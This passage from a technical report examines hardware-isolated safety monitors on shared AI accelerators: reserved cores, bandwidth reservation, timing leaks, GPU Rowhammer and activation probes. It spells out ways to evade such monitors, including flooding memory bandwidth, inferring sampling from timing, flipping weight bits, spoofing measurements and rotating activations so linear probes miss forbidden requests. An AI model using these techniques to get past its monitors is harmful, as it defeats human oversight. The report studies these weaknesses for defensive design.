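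The 11-tile chip layout has an area of 10.28 mm² in a 22-nanometre process. The communication unit takes up 7.7% of the accelerator's tile, far more than the 0.2% for the data-centre design, partly because this accelerator is tiny.

| Design | Built to | Who sets the rules | Reported cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Composite Enclaves* | Keep customers' tasks apart | One core in each cluster of eight | Clock about 11% slower | Circuit synthesis |
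| sNPU | Protect confidential models on phones | The main processor's secure mode | Almost no slowdown; about 1% more on-chip RAM | Prototype on reprogrammable chips |
| *Empowering Data Centers* | Protect tenants from one another and the operator | A security program on the accelerator | Inference about 1% slower; 0.2% of area | Synthesis and simulation |
| GuardAIn | Keep a malicious host out | The chip's control processor | 0.028 to 0.91% slower with long inputs | Real chip |
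| Barkhausen platform | Contain untrusted accelerators | The kernel tile | 7.7% of the accelerator's tile | Chip layout |

The filter's position seems to explain much of the difference in speed. *Composite Enclaves* checks each access inside the core, where any delay slows the clock. sNPU checks whole blocks before the DMA engine starts, and GuardAIn changes the host's access only at the start and end of a job.

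*Composite Enclaves*, GuardAIn and *Empowering Data Centers* all exclude denial of service from their threat models, so their results support the claim that neither tenants nor the host could alter a monitor's memory, but not the claim that the monitor would keep running under attack.

### A boundary that nobody can reprogram

All these designs depend on whoever sets the rules. Yao and colleagues wanted to remove that dependence for smartphones, whose owners run banking or medical programs alongside software they have no reason to trust. Their hardware has separate domains, each with its own processor and memory, for the ordinary operating system, security-critical programs, each input or output device and a resource manager. No software can change the boundaries between domains, because the designers did not want any component that all the domains would have to trust.

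The domains communicate only through hardware mailboxes, which are queues for messages. One end of a mailbox belongs permanently to one domain. The resource manager can lend the other end to another domain for a set time and number of messages. It cannot take that end back early, and the borrower can read a register to confirm that nothing else has access. A circuit called the reset guard also prevents the resource manager from resetting either domain while the loan lasts.

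The reset guard would be useful for a safety monitor, because without it an insider might keep restarting the monitor's core. A permanent connection to the monitor's mailbox would be safer than a time-limited loan, because an insider who controlled the resource manager could refuse to renew the loan.

The prototype combines an ordinary Arm processor with small microcontrollers on a reprogrammable chip. Yao and colleagues estimate the extra hardware at 1 to 2% of a modern phone chip and report that ordinary programs run as fast as before. The design needs little extra hardware partly because banking programs need little computing power, so their domains can use weak processors.

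If designers copied this arrangement exactly, a safety monitor would receive only what tenants' cores sent it, so it also needs a way to read the tenants' memory. Designers could put the monitor's program and weights in a small memory connected only to its own core, and give that core a separate connection for reading external memory. Tenants would then have no address for the monitor's private memory, and no change to the settings could create one. Yao and colleagues did not test such a one-way connection, but it would eliminate the filter rules as a possible point of failure.

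Giving the monitor private memory would make updates harder. An update needs a path for writing new weights into that memory, and neither tenants nor an insider can be allowed to use it. The boot code could load the weights at each reset and then disconnect the path, but every update would then require a restart.

### Chips that already have separate cores

NVIDIA could probably add a monitor to its GPUs through firmware, without designing a new core. One of the GPUs' existing management processors, the GPU System Processor, can reach everything on the chip.

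The same wide access is a drawback, because a bug anywhere in the System Processor's firmware could expose the monitor and every tenant at once. That firmware also handles requests from the driver, which a tenant may control when it rents a whole GPU, so the firmware needs strong trust in Yao and colleagues' sense. If the monitor shared the processor with the vendor's other firmware, it would be separate from the tenants, but at most privilege levels would separate it from that firmware. The monitor would be better placed on one of the other small cores, with access only to what it has to read. An operator could not arrange this alone, because the GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

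Tenstorrent's AI accelerators are a harder case because tenants program the small cores themselves. *A RISC-V Simulator for the Tenstorrent Tensix Architecture* (Brown and Arshad, 2026) describes two generations, one with up to 80 compute tiles and the other with up to 140. Each tile has about 1.5 MB of memory and five small RISC-V cores. Two of the cores move data, and three control the circuits that do the arithmetic. The user's program normally runs on all five, alongside Tenstorrent's firmware.

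An operator could reserve one tile for a monitor. That is 0.83% of the 120 working tiles on the newer chip that Brown and Arshad used. The tile's memory could hold the 640 KB of probe weights for an 80-layer model, with room left for the program.

A single network transaction can read or write the memory of any tile on the chip. Unless something restricts those transactions, a tenant's program on another tile could overwrite the monitor. The management processor is on the same network. Within each tile, the firmware receives its instructions through memory that all five cores share, so a tenant's program might interfere with those instructions too.

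The missing protection would belong in each tile's network interface, where the Barkhausen design has its communication units. Brown and Arshad's paper is about simulating the chip rather than securing it, so it isn't evidence that the interfaces lack such filters. An operator would have to find out whether they do before relying on a reserved tile. Tenstorrent's openness should help, since Brown and Arshad built their simulator entirely from public documentation, open-source software and measurements, and outsiders could use the same material to look for unfiltered paths.

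Safety islands like Arm's also have their own cores and memory, but their designers built them to catch random faults. A common technique is to run the same program on two cores in lockstep and compare the results at every step. If radiation flips a bit in one core, the results differ and the island raises an alarm. Lockstep doesn't detect an attacker who sends data that exploits a bug in the program, because both cores make the same mistake and the results still match.

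Paths to the island raise a similar problem. A safety engineer could reasonably accept one unfiltered path to its memory if random faults rarely hit it, but an attacker needs to find that path only once. The circuits could still be a good basis for a monitor, but evidence that they tolerate random faults does not show that they resist attacks.

### What a reserved core costs

Reserving a cluster takes up 6.25% of the example chip's computing power, so an operator with 10,000 such chips would give up the equivalent of 625.

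Many monitors need much less. The smallest processor tile in the layout by Pauls and colleagues takes up 0.43 mm², including 128 KB of memory and its communication unit. If the example chip measured 800 mm², a plausible size for a large data-centre chip, that tile would occupy about 0.05% of the area. The tile could hold El-Hadedy's rule for approving jobs, or linear probes for up to 16 layers if it stored nothing else.

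Probes for 80 layers need 640 KB. In that tile, 128 KB of memory takes up 0.30 mm², so four more blocks would bring the total to 1.63 mm², or 0.2% of the chip. A more advanced manufacturing process would shrink that area.

But a small core might be too slow. Checking each token takes 80 × 8,192 = 655,360 multiplications. A core that does one multiplication and addition per cycle at 1 GHz could check about 1,500 tokens a second. A chip serving many users at once could easily produce more than that, in which case the monitor would have to check only some tokens or layers. If it checked a single layer, the same core could handle about 122,000 tokens a second.

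The small AI accelerator on the Barkhausen chip performs 32 billion operations a second, or 16 billion multiply-adds, which would be enough for all 80 layers at about 24,000 tokens a second. With the extra memory, its tile would measure about 2.5 mm².

| Hardware reserved for the monitor | Cost on the example chip | Speed with probes on 80 layers |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster of eight cores | 6.25% of compute | Depends on the cluster; it can also repeat some of the tenants' work |
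| Small core with 640 KB | About 0.2% of area | About 1,500 tokens a second |
| Small accelerator with the same memory | About 0.3% of area | About 24,000 tokens a second |

These speeds are upper limits, because they leave out the time needed to fetch the activations.

The filters can reduce the tenants' computing power more than the monitor does. If the example chip lost 11% of its clock speed, as the accelerator in *Composite Enclaves* did, and one cluster were reserved for the monitor, the tenants would keep about 83% of the original computing power. With filters like those in *Empowering Data Centers*, which slow inference by about 1%, they would keep about 93%.

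A small dedicated core is much cheaper than a cluster, but it has to be designed into the chip. An operator can reserve a cluster on chips it already owns, as long as the chips have filters that tenants cannot change, and can return the cluster to tenants if the monitor proves useless.

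## What separated cores still share

A monitor with its own core and private memory still has to fetch the tenants' activations from external memory. Its requests travel over the same links and through the same caches and memory controllers as the tenants' requests, and its core usually shares their power supply and clock. Tenants can therefore affect the monitor without addressing its memory. Access filters don't prevent this, because the tenants are allowed to make all the requests that cause it.

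There are three such effects:

- *Delay*: the tenants' load slows the monitor, which then reports too late or misses events.
- *Leakage*: a tenant learns what the monitor checks, or when, usually by timing its own program.
- *Disturbance*: a tenant's activity physically flips stored bits, such as those in the monitor's weights.

Disturbance can make a monitor's verdicts wrong. Delay and leakage don't change the verdicts, but delay may limit how much the monitor checks, and leakage helps a tenant evade it.

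### When the monitor falls behind

Suppose the link to the example chip's external memory carries 1,000 GB a second. The monitor runs linear probes on all 80 layers of tenant A's model, and the chip writes each activation to external memory as one byte, so each token produces 655,360 bytes. If A's model processes about 24,400 tokens a second, the monitor has to read 16 GB a second, or 1.6% of the link's capacity.

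The monitor can keep up until the tenants request more than 984 GB a second. Beyond that, its share of the bandwidth depends on how the memory controller orders requests. If the controller serves them first come, first served, the monitor receives roughly *C* × *m* / (*m* + *t*), where *C* is the capacity, *m* is the monitor's demand and *t* is the tenants' demand. The table assumes that the chip can store 3 GB of unread activations before it has to overwrite them.

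| Tenants' demand (GB/s) | Monitor receives (GB/s) | Time until storage is full | Activations missed after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 984 | 16 | Never | None |
| 1,184 | 13.3 | 1.1 seconds | 17% |
| 1,584 | 10 | 0.5 seconds | 37.5% |
| 3,184 | 5 | 0.3 seconds | 69% |

Tenants can cause this without being hostile. Noor and colleagues explain that memory bandwidth limits text generation because the chip has to reload the whole model for each new token. A chip generating text may therefore fill the link in normal use.

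The table also assumes that A's tokens keep coming at the same rate. If tenant B's traffic slows A's job as much as it slows the monitor, the monitor has less to check and may keep up. Such a slowdown is likely while A generates text. But when A's model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens at once, and its speed is limited by arithmetic instead of bandwidth. A could then produce activations at nearly full speed while B's traffic delays the monitor's reads.

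A controller that gave each of the 16 clusters an equal turn would solve much of the problem. The monitor could then have up to 62.5 GB a second, about four times what it needs. The controller would have to count each tenant's DMA transfers against that tenant's turns, or the tenant could use DMA to get extra bandwidth.

A shared clock can delay the monitor even when the link is free. Many chips lower their clock speed when they draw too much power or get too hot. If the monitor's core must run at full speed to check 24,400 tokens a second, and the tenants' load makes the chip cut the clock by 10%, the monitor can check only 21,960 tokens a second.

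### Reserving bandwidth, giving priority or holding results

Designers could reserve 16 GB a second for the monitor, which would take 1.6% of the bandwidth from tenants. But activations can arrive in bursts. A prompt of 20,000 tokens produces 13.1 GB of them, and if the chip processes that prompt in a fifth of a second, the monitor needs about 66 GB a second to keep pace. Reserving that much would require 6.6% of the bandwidth, and most of it would sit idle between prompts. Existing schemes such as NVIDIA's MIG may also divide bandwidth too coarsely to reserve such a small share.

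With *priority*, the monitor's requests go ahead of the tenants', and the tenants use whatever bandwidth is left, so none sits idle. The monitor waits only for the transfer in progress, which takes about 66 nanoseconds for a 64 KB block. Every junction on the network-on-chip has to apply the priority, because the monitor's request could otherwise get stuck before it reaches the memory controller. The monitor also needs an upper limit on its bandwidth, or a bug in it could starve the tenants.

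The chip could instead hold A's results until the monitor has checked them. The load then slows A without creating a gap in the monitoring. If the tenants request 1,584 GB a second, A gets results at about 15,300 tokens a second instead of 24,400. Holding results works whatever causes the delay, including a slower clock, but A's job has to pause whenever the storage for unread activations is full, and B can slow A's results by flooding the link. Holding fails if the results have another way out, such as a DMA engine that copies them to the host without waiting for approval.

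It seems best to reserve bandwidth for the normal load, which would keep the monitor up to date most of the time, and to have the chip hold results only during bursts.

### What tenants can learn from timing

Giving the monitor priority can reveal when it is checking. If tenant A's memory reads slow down slightly whenever the monitor is active, A can detect this by measuring its own speed. The same leak occurs if tenants may borrow the monitor's reserved bandwidth while it is idle. A monitor that checks only a sample of jobs depends on tenants not knowing which ones, so a tenant with this information could run forbidden work between checks.

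Schneider and colleagues note that leaks of this kind often result from shared computing resources, and that most commercial trusted execution environments, which are designed to protect customers' data, explicitly exclude such leaks from their threat models.

Banerjee, Ramrakhyani and colleagues (2020) addressed this problem directly in *SESAME*, which they designed to keep customers' models and inputs secret from other tenants and the cloud provider, not for safety monitors. They started from the fact that a neural network's layers use different amounts of memory bandwidth, so an attacker who can read a chip's bandwidth counters can work out a model's structure even if its data and addresses are encrypted.

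SESAME's *traffic shaper* hides these differences. It splits all of a tenant's memory transfers into bursts of equal size and sends one burst each time a timer expires. If no real request is waiting, it sends a fake one to an unused part of the memory, so an observer sees a constant stream whatever the model is doing.

*Partitioned queues* close another channel. The accelerator has separate units for loading data, computing and storing results, which pass instructions to one another through queues. If tenants share a queue, one can infer what another is doing from how full the queue is, and can even disrupt the order of the other's work. SESAME gives each tenant its own section of every queue. It also divides the on-chip memory into 16 KB regions, checks who owns a region before each access, and clears private data when a tenant leaves.

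Banerjee and colleagues built a prototype for up to four tenants on an FPGA, a chip with reprogrammable logic, and ran six image classifiers on it. Without shaping, their attack found every layer boundary in three of the networks with no false alarms. With shaping, at most 3% of the boundaries it reported in those networks were real. For the other three networks, the attack could not find all the boundaries even with more than 10,000 times as many false alarms. With the protections, the prototype used about 30% more logic and roughly twice as many registers.

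The paper's introduction gives a slowdown of 3.96 to 29.2%. Its abstract puts the upper end at 34.87%, and the detailed results cover a slightly wider range:

| How tenants share the accelerator | With the faster cipher (QARMA-128) | With the slower cipher (AES-128) |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 3.77–25.81% | 4.92–34.87% |
| Four at once | 3.31–12.78% | 4.86–16.73% |

The slowdown within each range depends largely on what the tenant wants to keep secret. Secret inputs require encryption and clearing of on-chip memory. A secret model also requires the traffic shaper, and its weights add to the memory that has to be cleared. The figures for four tenants look better partly because each tenant had only a quarter of the bandwidth, 100 MB a second instead of 400. This already slowed the unprotected version, so the protections added less to the running time.

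A safety monitor could use a shaper to send a constant 16 GB of requests a second, some of them fake. Tenants could not tell from the load on the link when the monitor was checking something, but they could also never use the bandwidth it didn't need.

Shaping the tenants' traffic would also limit delay by capping how much each can request. But in SESAME, the tenant's software turns the shaper on to protect the tenant's own secrets. A tenant trying to flood the memory would leave it off, so on a chip with a safety monitor the hardware would have to impose the cap. Banerjee and colleagues exclude denial of service by a malicious program from their threat model, along with leaks through power, temperature and electromagnetic radiation.

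SESAME dates from 2020, and language models have since become a much larger part of the load on AI chips. Their requests vary widely in length, which makes it harder to choose one constant rate without wasting bandwidth or slowing work at busy times. Later designs such as *Empowering Data Centers* and GuardAIn concentrate on who can access memory. Researchers have also found more leaks. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on bit flips in GPU memory, cites 2023 work on leaks between GPUs in the same machine and 2025 work on leaks from the link between processor and GPU under confidential computing.

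### Bit flips in GPU memory

Rowhammer is a weakness of DRAM, the memory chips that accelerators use as external memory. Repeatedly accessing one row of memory cells can flip bits in neighbouring rows. Researchers have known about it in ordinary computers for over a decade, but *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first to demonstrate it on a discrete graphics card.

Almost all the affected GPUs use GDDR6 memory, which is common in workstation and gaming cards. The largest data-centre accelerators normally use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead.

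| Research | Memory with bit flips | Tested without bit flips |
|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer*, July 2025 | GDDR6 on the RTX A6000 | HBM2e on the A100; GDDR6 on a laptop RTX 3080 |
| Studies from spring 2026, according to Tom's Hardware | Most of 25 GPUs with GDDR6 | GDDR6X and GDDR7 |
| Lin and colleagues, August 2026 | GDDR6 on the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | HBM, GDDR6X and newer GPUs with GDDR6 |

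Any tenant can carry out the attack, because it requires only running ordinary GPU programs, without administrator rights or physical access. Early attacks damaged the accuracy of another user's AI model, but the 2026 attacks also gave the attacker control of the host. Bit flips can corrupt page tables, so a tenant could use them to bypass address checks that rely on tables in DRAM. Filter rules in on-chip registers don't have this weakness.

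The Hacker News (2025) reported that NVIDIA initially advised turning on error-correcting code (ECC). ECC stores extra bits that let the GPU correct a single flipped bit in a small block of data and detect two. Three or more may go unnoticed. ECC was enough while flips were rare. On the A6000, the earlier studies had found between 16 and 758 flips per gigabyte, whereas Lin and colleagues found about 114,000 with ECC off, and more than 377,000 on the A5000.

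With ECC on, their attack still caused an average of one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000, and each error put the GPU out of service until someone reset it. They also took control of the host from an unprivileged program. They tested that attack with a single tenant on the GPU, so the result applies more to a tenant who rents a whole GPU and wants to remove the monitor than to one who wants to attack a neighbour.

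NVIDIA has since broadened its advice. It now recommends combining ECC with an IOMMU, monitoring for memory errors and unexpected resets, reviewing how tenants share GPUs, and using data-centre products where security matters most, according to OSG (2026). Schneier reports in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that an IOMMU, which filters the GPU's requests to host memory, stops two of the three attacks from spring 2026 but not the third. NVIDIA says an IOMMU can block or substantially limit the newest attack's route to the host.

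ECC on GDDR6 uses 6.25% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%, and the cloud provider that Lin and colleagues used did not let customers turn it on. Better protection would have to come from the hardware. Sims's *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* describes refresh management, which gives neighbouring cells time to recover when one row is accessed too often. Lin and colleagues think it may explain why some GDDR6X chips showed no bit flips.

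The attacks published so far pose less of a threat to accelerators that use HBM. But an attack's failure on a few GPU models doesn't show that HBM is safe, and Lin and colleagues expect others to extend their work to newer GPUs.

### Why on-die memory is safer for the monitor

DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the chip has to refresh every row periodically, within 32 milliseconds for GDDR6. Rowhammer speeds up the leak. The memory beside a chip's cores is normally SRAM, which stores each bit in a loop of transistors that keeps its state as long as the power is on. SRAM doesn't need refreshing, so Rowhammer in its usual form does not apply. If the SRAM is also private to the monitor, tenants cannot read or write it.

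Even a small monitor could be corrupted in DRAM. At the rate Lin and colleagues measured on the A5000 with ECC off, 640 KB of probe weights would contain about 240 bits that an attacker could flip, if the attacker could reach all the neighbouring rows. Unused rows around the monitor's memory would make that harder. A model with 8 billion 8-bit weights would contain about 3 million such bits and is far too large to move into SRAM, so designs like *BARE-AI* would have to detect damage to its weights.

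SRAM can still fail if the supply voltage drops or radiation hits it, so it also needs error correction. The boot code's check of the copied weights would catch any bits that had flipped in DRAM before the copy. The activations that the monitor reads remain exposed, and a flipped bit there could hide a warning sign or set off a false alarm even if the monitor is intact.

### What reserved hardware removes, and what it costs

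The costs below are for the example chip, with 640 KB of probe weights.

| Reserved for the monitor | Delay | Leakage | Disturbance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cluster of cores | Removes the wait for a core | Removes leaks through shared cores | No effect | 6.25% of compute |
| Bandwidth on every shared link | Removes queues up to the reserved rate | Removes leaks through bandwidth only if tenants can never borrow it | No effect | 1.6% of bandwidth, or 6.6% to cover bursts |
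| Private SRAM | Removes the wait for the monitor's own program and weights | Removes their traces in shared caches | Removes Rowhammer for the monitor, but not for the data it reads | About 0.2% of chip area |
| A separate clock and power supply | Reduces slowdowns, though heat still spreads | Reduces leaks through power and speed | Reduces errors from voltage drops | Extra circuits; no compute or bandwidth |

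On a GPU with GDDR6, ECC takes as large a share of memory as the cluster takes of compute, and it may also slow every tenant. If a small dedicated core replaced the cluster, ECC could be the protection with the highest overhead.

Bandwidth is the hardest resource to reserve efficiently. If the monitor checks a tenth of the tokens at unpredictable times, it uses on average only 1.6 of its reserved 16 GB/s. The other 14.4 GB/s must stay idle or carry fake requests, because if tenants could use it, they would notice when the monitor took it back.

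## What an isolated monitor can see and stop

A monitor with its own core, memory and bandwidth can run without any tenant altering or delaying it. But isolation doesn't ensure that every job goes through the monitor, or that the monitor receives accurate data about each job. Anderson's requirement that the checks always be invoked depends on both.

*TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) illustrates the difference with a monitor for image classifiers in small devices. Its decision circuit checks whether eight measurements of each inference (one run of the model on one input) look normal. The circuit is in reprogrammable logic, separate from the processor that runs the classifier, but in the prototype that processor also computes the measurements. Software that took over the processor could send eight normal values every time, and the circuit would pass them. Sateesan and Dushku exclude this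 attack from their threat model and leave dedicated measuring circuits for future work. On a shared AI chip, a tenant trying to evade the monitor would probably try this attack first.

The monitor therefore needs taps, which are points where the hardware copies data to it without the tenant's help. A tap on the command queue shows which jobs start, but not the data they use. A tap at the memory controllers shows everything that enters or leaves external memory, but misses values that stay in on-chip memory. A tap inside the cores could show every intermediate result, which is far more data than a small monitor can read.

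### The interpretation gap

Even a perfect tap gives the monitor only addresses and numbers. A block of 8,192 bytes could be the activations of a model's 40th layer, a strip of a photograph or part of a spreadsheet. The tenant's software determines which it is, and the hardware does not record this. A tenant can exploit this interpretation gap without tampering with the monitor.

Suppose a probe reads three activations, has the weights (1, 0, 0) and raises an alarm when its score exceeds 5. A forbidden request produces the activations (9, 1, 2), so the score is 9 and the alarm goes off. The tenant then reorders the model's units so that the same request produces (1, 2, 9), and reorders the next layer's weights to match. The model still gives the same answers, but the probe's score is now 1 and the alarm does not go off.

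Reordering is the simplest way to disguise activations, but the tenant can use any invertible matrix *R*. If the next layer multiplies the activations *a* by the weights *W*, the tenant can store *Ra* instead of *a* and replace *W* with *WR*⁻¹. The result doesn't change, because (*WR*⁻¹)(*Ra*) = *Wa*. The tenant only has to undo the change before any step that treats the numbers individually, such as setting negative values to zero. Duan's repair for outdated probes, which maps new activations back to old ones, might reverse this, but only if the tenant supplied genuine activations from both versions.

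The chip can measure multiplications, bytes moved and power used, whatever the tenant's data represents and however the tenant arranges it. These totals could help enforce a limit on the size of a training run. They can't show what a model's output is about, because an answer about explosives takes about as many multiplications as an equally long answer about cooking.

An operator could close the gap by running only models it has prepared itself, because it would then know where each layer's activations are. AI companies that monitor the users of their own models already do this, but a tenant who rents a chip to run its own code may not want to give up that freedom.

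Alternatively, the tenant could declare which addresses hold which layer, and the monitor could repeat a sample of the arithmetic to see whether the declared inputs and weights give the declared outputs. The monitor would also have to check that a hash of the weights matches that of the model its probe works on. Otherwise the tenant could run the rearranged model and declare it accurately, and every sample would pass.

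### Detecting a damaged model

The counters in *BARE-AI* summarise each layer's activations, whereas ordinary performance counters record events such as operations and memory transfers. The summaries include the share of values near zero, how evenly the values are spread, how extreme the outliers are and how far the overall pattern has moved from a stored reference. A small classifier on the chip uses them to check whether someone has flipped bits in the model's weights.

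TERMon checks for similar damage with far less information, using eight numbers. Two are the input image's average and a measure of how much it varies. Three come from inside the network: the first layer's average activation and share of zeros, and the largest activation in a later layer. The last three describe how confident the classifier is in its answer.

Before deployment, Sateesan and Dushku ran 50,000 clean images through the classifier and recorded the normal range of each number for each of the ten kinds of object it recognises. The monitor flags an inference if any of the eight numbers falls outside the range for the object the classifier reports. The ranges are wide enough that each number should fall outside its range in only 0.125% of clean cases, which adds up to 1% for all eight.

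The circuit checks all the ranges at once. It compares each number with 20 thresholds (a lower and an upper limit for each kind of object) and matches the 160 yes-or-no results against ten stored patterns. This takes two clock cycles. The thresholds and patterns take up 720 bytes, less than a tenth of what a linear probe for one large layer would need.

To test the monitor, Sateesan and Dushku flipped random bits in the classifier's weights. Of 18 damaged versions with 32-bit weights, eight stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy, and the monitor flagged about 1% of their inferences, the same as for the undamaged model. The other ten lost 50 to 74 percentage points of accuracy, and the monitor flagged between 66.5% and 100% of their inferences, 88.1% on average. Harmless damage therefore did not raise the flag rate, which is useful on a satellite, where restoring a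 model takes a lot of resources. However, the 18 versions are snapshots of only three sequences of flips, so they amount to fewer than 18 independent tests.

TERMon does much worse at detecting problem inputs to an intact model. It flagged 13.6% of photographs from an unrelated collection of house numbers. Sateesan and Dushku also altered images to fool the classifier. Of the images that succeeded, TERMon flagged 16.1% of those made with one method and 1.3% of those made with another. Catching a tenant's forbidden work is closer to detecting problem inputs than to detecting a damaged model, because the tenant's model is probably intact.

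*BARE-AI* covers larger models and more attacks. Its detection accuracy reaches 98% on image models and ranges from 74 to 95% on three language models with at most about a billion parameters. On image models, accuracy was at least 93.8% even when attackers knew which statistics the counters measured and chose bit flips to avoid disturbing them. Flips in a weight's less significant bits were the hardest to detect, with 70 to 75% accuracy and a false-positive rate of 10 to 15%, but they also do the least harm.

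*BARE-AI* obtained these results by emulating the counters in software on a GPU and combining three large classifiers to reach a verdict. Its area and energy estimates are for a much smaller classifier designed for the chip, with layers of 16, 8 and 4 neurons, and it gives no separate accuracy for that version. One of the most informative measurements in its ranking is the model's loss, which normally can't be calculated without the correct answer, and a chip in use doesn't have that answer.

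The estimated overhead is under 4% of the area and under 3% of the energy of a small accelerator, plus about 10% more time per inference. With only 20 counters, the extra time falls to 6.3% and accuracy is 93.6%. Even that version would slow tenants about as much as reserving one of the example chip's 16 clusters.

### Detecting forbidden requests

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations in a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a large commercial language model, while it processes the user's prompt. The task is difficult because legitimate security work involves many of the same questions.

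Long prompts were the main obstacle. A simple linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks hidden in whole codebases, because a few harmful tokens barely change the average. The design the researchers selected averages the scores within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of those attacks, although they had trained it only on short prompts.

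The table compares this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the researchers instructed to judge the same prompts.

| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on ordinary very long prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
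| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over a conversation | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks disguised as part of a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. It also works well as a first stage. When Kramár and colleagues accepted the probe's clearest results and sent the uncertain 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall error was lower than with either method alone, though the margins of uncertainty are wide. A small isolated core on a shared chip could run a probe on every request and send uncertain ones to a larger model elsewhere.

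These results informed probes that Google now uses in its public Gemini services, which makes them the strongest evidence that reading activations is practical at scale. But the probes are software, and Google controls the model, so users can choose how to word a request but can't rearrange the activations. Kramár and colleagues also concede their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

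Operators may want many monitors at once, each for a different kind of behaviour. To allow this, *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) reduces each monitor to a handful of logic gates. It starts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at any time. People can often give a feature a name, such as "mentions a special offer". *GATEWATCH* turns each feature it needs into a yes-or-no value and combines these values with a rule such as "feature 1 or feature 2, but not feature 3".

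Spanioli and David built such monitors for 24 text-classification tasks on Gemma-2-9B, an open language model with 9 billion parameters. On average, a monitor used 3.8 features and 3.5 gates and reached 80.5% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the best conventional probes. The monitors did best on tasks that depend on whether certain ideas appear in the text, such as spam detection, and worse on tasks that depend on how statements relate, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The tasks were standard benchmarks, and Spanioli and David have not tested the monitors on dangerous requests or on AI agents at work.

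The model kept 97 to 98% of its normal speed on an A100 GPU with 1,000 of these monitors running beside it, although many were artificial ones made for the load test. The monitors ran as lookup tables in ordinary GPU software. Building the gates as a circuit would save little, because a rule takes up only 8 bytes. Nearly all of a monitor's 26 KB is weights for computing its features, which takes about 14,000 multiplications per token. A small core that does a billion multiplications a second could run one monitor on about 73,000 tokens a second. But the features come from nearly all of the model's 42 layers, so the core would need activations from most of them.

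| Monitor | What ran in dedicated hardware | Language models tested | What the monitor has to be able to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BARE-AI* | Nothing; the circuit exists only as a design | Three, up to about 1 billion parameters | A clean copy of the model to record the reference from |
| TERMon (Sateesan and Dushku) | The decision circuit | None | The eight measurements |
| Gemini probes (Kramár and colleagues) | Nothing | Gemini 2.5 Flash | The usual arrangement of activations |
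| GateWatch (Spanioli and David) | Nothing | Gemma-2-9B | The usual arrangement, and a sparse autoencoder trained for that model |

All four monitors rely on the cooperation of whoever runs the model. That is reasonable for *BARE-AI* and TERMon, since an owner wants to know about damage to its own model. None of the tests involved a tenant that rearranged its model to mislead the monitor. Even an honest tenant's fine-tuning can make a probe outdated.

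### Ten thousand false alarms a day

TERMon raised false alarms on 1.03% of 8,000 clean images. At that rate, a chip that ran a million clean inferences a day would produce about 10,300 false alarms. Reviewing each one for a minute would take 172 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 20 people.

Real problems would be hard to find among the false alarms. Suppose that 100 of the million inferences came from a damaged model and the monitor caught 88.1% of them, its average in the tests. There would be 88 true alarms and about 10,300 false ones, so only one alarm in 118 would be real. False alarms dominate because clean inferences are about 10,000 times as common as damaged ones.

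A damaged model stays damaged, so the monitor can wait for repeated flags. If it raises an alarm only when at least two of the last three inferences were flagged, and each is flagged independently with probability *p*, the chance of an alarm in any three is:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

For *p* = 0.0103, this is about 0.03%. Sateesan and Dushku also calculate the effect of a stricter rule that requires four flags in six. The table's last column covers the harmful damage that was hardest to detect, where the monitor flagged only 66.5% of inferences.

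| Rule | False alarms per million clean inferences | Chance of catching the damage within 12 inferences |
|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 10,300 | Almost 100% |
| Two of the last three | About 210 | At least 99% |
| Four of the last six | About 0.1, or one every nine days | 93.6% |

The improvement is large, but the calculation assumes that false alarms are unrelated. A tenant might send a batch of unusual but harmless images that causes several flags in a row. Sateesan and Dushku say that anyone choosing a rule should first test it on clean inferences in the order they actually occur.

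Waiting also doesn't help against a single forbidden request, because the monitor has only one chance to catch it. A tenant that knew the rule could also space out its forbidden requests so that four rarely fell within any six requests. In both cases, each verdict has to be reliable by itself. Kramár and colleagues therefore set their probe's threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Even so, a false-alarm rate of 0.7% on short prompts would mean 7,000 false alarms per million such prompts.

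### When an alarm stops other people's work

If each of the 10,300 false alarms stopped the whole example chip for one second, every tenant would lose almost three hours a day. If each alarm required a ten-second reset, the resets would take 103,000 seconds, which is longer than a day.

If tenant A's images caused the alarms, tenant B's 56 cores would stop too, even though tenant B had done nothing wrong. A tenant could also sabotage a rival by running something that looked suspicious whenever it wanted to interrupt the rival's work.

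The hardware should therefore be able to stop one tenant's clusters and leave the others running. It would have to cancel that tenant's queued DMA transfers, keep the tenant's memory for inspection, and avoid resetting shared parts such as the memory controllers. *BARE-AI* includes an option to halt only the affected block of a chip, but does not test it on hardware.

Instead of halting after a single flag, the chip could hold back one answer while a larger model checks it, as in the two-stage arrangement for Gemini. A false alarm would then delay one reply by perhaps a few seconds. The chip could reserve halts for repeated flags or flags that the larger model confirms.

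### Stopping a job or holding its results

A monitor does the most good if it can act before a job has any effect. El-Hadedy's gate does this by refusing to start any job that a separate board has not approved. That board encrypts the job's 12 register writes together, adds a sequence number and computes a tag, a check value that nobody can produce without the secret key. The ordinary software delivers this package to the gate but cannot usefully change it. The gate then takes four steps:

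1. It holds the whole package and checks the tag.
2. It checks that the sequence number is higher than that of any job it has accepted before.
3. It records the number as used.
4. It writes the 12 values to the accelerator's registers itself, with the start bit last.

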